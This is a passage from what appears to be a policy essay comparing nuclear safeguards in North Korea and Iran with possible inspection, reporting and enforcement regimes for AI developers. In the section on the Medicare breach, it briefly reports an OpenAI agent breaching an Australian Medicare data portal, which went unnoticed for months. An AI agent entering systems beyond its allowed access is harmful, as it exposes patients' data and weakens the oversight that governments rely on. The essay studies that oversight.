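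Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, believed that sanctions had helped bring North Korea to a deal in 1994. The deal froze the plutonium programme but broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 14 years after the samples failed to match.

The case largely supports Iklé, since the inspectors were right and the state still built a bomb. But detection gave other governments many years to act, and they used that time to obtain a freeze that lasted about eight years. We also cannot tell from this case how many other states decided against cheating because they expected a stronger response.

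### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak that Iran had not declared. The investigation that followed found, among other things, that Iran had experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

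Iran accepted strict limits under a 2015 deal that suspended those sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% by June 2025. This contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

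On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* had treated the agency's evidence as compelling and as a reason to negotiate while there was still time. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later.

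Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and they still have not seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants but also broke the inspectors' continuity of knowledge. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran's obligations. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

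By November 2026 inspectors had not checked Iran's enriched uranium for 17 months. Turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts would take only 7 to 10 days. Iran's stock was a gas, which would take longer, but less than 17 months. Earlier in 2026 satellite images had shown vehicles regularly coming and going near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

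#### Who is to blame for the lost access?

Iran blames the alleged breach on its attackers, as a foreign ministry spokesman argued in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its envoy to the agency told the board that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle and that inspectors had long been ready to return, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

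The dates partly support each side. The board made its finding the day before the first bombs fell, so the attacks cannot have caused the failures it listed, though they do explain why the inspections stopped. But 13 declared facilities escaped damage in 2025, and Iran let inspectors into only the three at Bushehr in the months before the agency's June 2026 report. Fear of another attack might partly explain the restrictions, but the agency maintains that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

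In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council again, by 23 votes to 3. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has offered to accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards resuming inspections, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency still could not rule out that someone had diverted material.

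Iklé worried mainly that governments would do too little after finding a violation. In Iran, a very forceful response left inspectors knowing less than before. They could at least look for the uranium and measure it if Iran let them back in. Bombing a rival's data centre, however, might destroy the only record of what its chips had computed, leaving no way to find out afterwards.

### Facilities and decisions

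Brundage, who also led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, wrote about the first strikes in June 2025, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He supports an IAEA for AI and thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he points out that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about it.

The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not settle. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem, because inspectors can verify large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision about what to do with the uranium. He expects that inspectors could keep track of the ten largest AI data centres but would struggle with the top thousand. It might also be very hard to find out whether a company had switched off an important safety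 feature because the feature was slowing down automated research.

An inspector who knew where to look could check the software settings to see whether a safeguard had been switched off, but a plan to switch it off next month might never be written down. Rules that require proof of bad intent would therefore often apply too late. It would be better to forbid the act itself, for example by requiring approval before anyone disables a named safeguard.

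### Why governments do not demand inspections

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to accuse a state backed by a great power.

The reluctance makes sense for each government individually. A government that asks for an inspection has to name the suspect, and may have to reveal how it learned of the violation. The suspect's patron can punish the accuser by cutting aid or trade. The accuser looks careless or malicious if inspectors find nothing. Even if they find a violation, the patron may block any penalty.

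Suppose a successful response would benefit the accuser ten times as much as the patron's retaliation would harm it. Inspectors have a 50% chance of finding proof, but because of the patron there is only a 10% chance that a response would follow. The accuser's expected benefit is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1, or half the harm from retaliation, so it does better to keep quiet and hope that someone else complains. Governments far from the danger have even less reason to speak up. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

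Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose using a large enough anomaly in a site's computing as an automatic trigger. Nobody would then have to make an accusation, so the patron would have nobody to punish for making one.

The size of discrepancy that triggers an inspection would matter a great deal. If 100 honest data centres each closed a compute balance every month, a limit of two standard deviations would cause about 27 mistaken inspections a year. A limit of three would cause fewer than two, but would miss more violations. Governments would find it easier to agree on a limit before they knew who would exceed it.

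Automatic visits would help only with the first obstacle. Iran's case reached the Security Council over Russian and Chinese objections, and both countries could still block the council from acting. A stronger agreement would also make the first penalty automatic. For instance, suppliers could stop delivering chips to a site until inspectors had explained the anomaly. A great power might refuse to sign an agreement with that clause, but at least the others would know its position before they relied on the agreement.

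A trigger of this kind could not cover dangerous behaviour in an opaque model, which inspectors cannot yet measure with a known error.

### How much time would an AI violation leave?

Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around detection time. The 2015 deal with Iran instead limited the country's nuclear capacity so that it would need about a year to build a weapon after deciding to do so, a period negotiators called the breakout time.

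Brundage thinks some important changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months. Nobody knows yet, but we can at least estimate how long some of the steps take. The training times below assume chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at half that speed.

| Step or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Training with 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 23 days |
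| The same training on 100,000 chips | 2.3 days |
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit link | 80 seconds |
| Reporting a critical incident in New York | 72 hours |
| Reporting a critical incident in California | 15 days from discovery |

A developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish the forbidden training run before either deadline expired, even if someone noticed it on the first day, so reporting periods would not prevent it. Inspectors would need monitoring that alerts them during the run, and someone would need the authority to stop it within hours. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time, as the Iran deal did. If fast links could connect no more than 10,000 chips, the run would take 23 days instead of about two.

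A deadline for correcting the violation does not help once someone has copied the weights. Returning or deleting one copy does not rule out others, so only prevention is of much use against this kind of violation.

Developers also release new models faster than officials complete most investigations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. A developer might replace a model before an inspector had finished a two-month investigation of it. The finding would then matter only if the new model had the same flaw, and the inspector would have to run new tests to find out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chemical weapons inspection procedures, which have changed little since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change every 6 to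 24 months.

#### The Medicare breach

Reporting rules are better suited to incidents where early warning limits the damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

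The government therefore spent at least two months unaware of the breach. If the effects had been more serious, it would have lost time it needed to close the hole, warn patients and check other systems. A deadline such as California's might not have prevented the delay, because a developer that noticed a June breach in late August could report it in September and still be on time. California's reports go to the state's own authorities, but a foreign government whose system an agent has entered needs to hear directly.

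A developer can take longer to discover a flaw than to report it. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that appears once in a million uses, and people use the model ten million times a day. If the developer takes 30 days to notice the flaw and another 15 to report it, the flaw will have appeared about 450 times before the authorities hear of it. Cutting the reporting period to three days would reduce that only to about 330.

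### Which responses can be reversed?

Authorities who suspect a violation can choose from many responses besides fines. The table lists them roughly from mild to severe. Its last column is a judgement about how much evidence each response should require, not a summary of existing law.

| Response | Can it be reversed? | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a declaration | Yes | A discrepancy in the records |
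| Extra inspections | Yes, but inspectors cannot unlearn secrets | Reasonable suspicion |
| Restricting or pausing a model | Yes, except for lost time and sales | Signs of a serious risk |
| Retraining a model | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights | A flaw that testers can reproduce |
| Withdrawing a model for good | Partly, because customers may not return | Strong evidence of danger |
| Deleting the weights | No, if no copy survives | Strong evidence, and a way to find copies |
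| Cutting off a state's chip supply | Partly | Evidence that other suppliers accept |
| Attacking a data centre | No | More than a test of an opaque model can provide |

Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls it. Within minutes, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. An inspector who wants withdrawal to remain possible has to raise concerns before the weights are public.

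Weak evidence can justify a response that is cheap and temporary. In the example where a test flagged 24 of 200 models, only 5 of the 24 were dangerous, so a flagged model had about a 21% chance of being dangerous. If a two-week pause costs a developer $20 million, pausing a flagged model is worthwhile as long as a dangerous one would otherwise do more than about $96 million of damage in those two weeks. If permanent withdrawal costs $1 billion, a dangerous model would have to do more than about $4.8 billion of damage to justify it. Authorities could therefore pause all 24 models, use the time for better tests, and withdraw only those for which the evidence of danger became much stronger.

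This works only if the better tests exist. If two more weeks of work left the chance at 21%, the authorities would have to either release a model that might be dangerous or keep extending a pause that was meant to be temporary. Repeated extensions would cost an innocent developer as much as a ban. The law should therefore specify in advance when a pause ends and who decides, and perhaps provide compensation for developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

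#### Breaches that need no proof of danger

The IAEA's finding against Iran suggests another way to act without proof that a model is dangerous. The agency's board found that Iran had failed to cooperate, and that inspectors therefore could not verify that no uranium had been diverted. The board could find a breach without claiming that Iran had diverted uranium or built a bomb, because obstructing inspectors is itself a breach under safeguards.

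An AI rule could work the same way. Refusing access to a model, losing the training logs or missing a reporting deadline would each be a violation, and an inspector could prove it from records without understanding the model. The response could become more severe the longer the obstruction lasted, from extra inspections to a ban on new training runs. A developer with something to hide might still prefer the penalty for obstruction, so it would have to be at least as severe as the penalty for whatever violation the developer might be hiding.

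The rule would have to require developers to cooperate rather than to prove that their models are harmless. A developer can provide access to its logs, its staff and the model itself and still be unable to prove this, so requiring proof would put every developer of an opaque model in breach.
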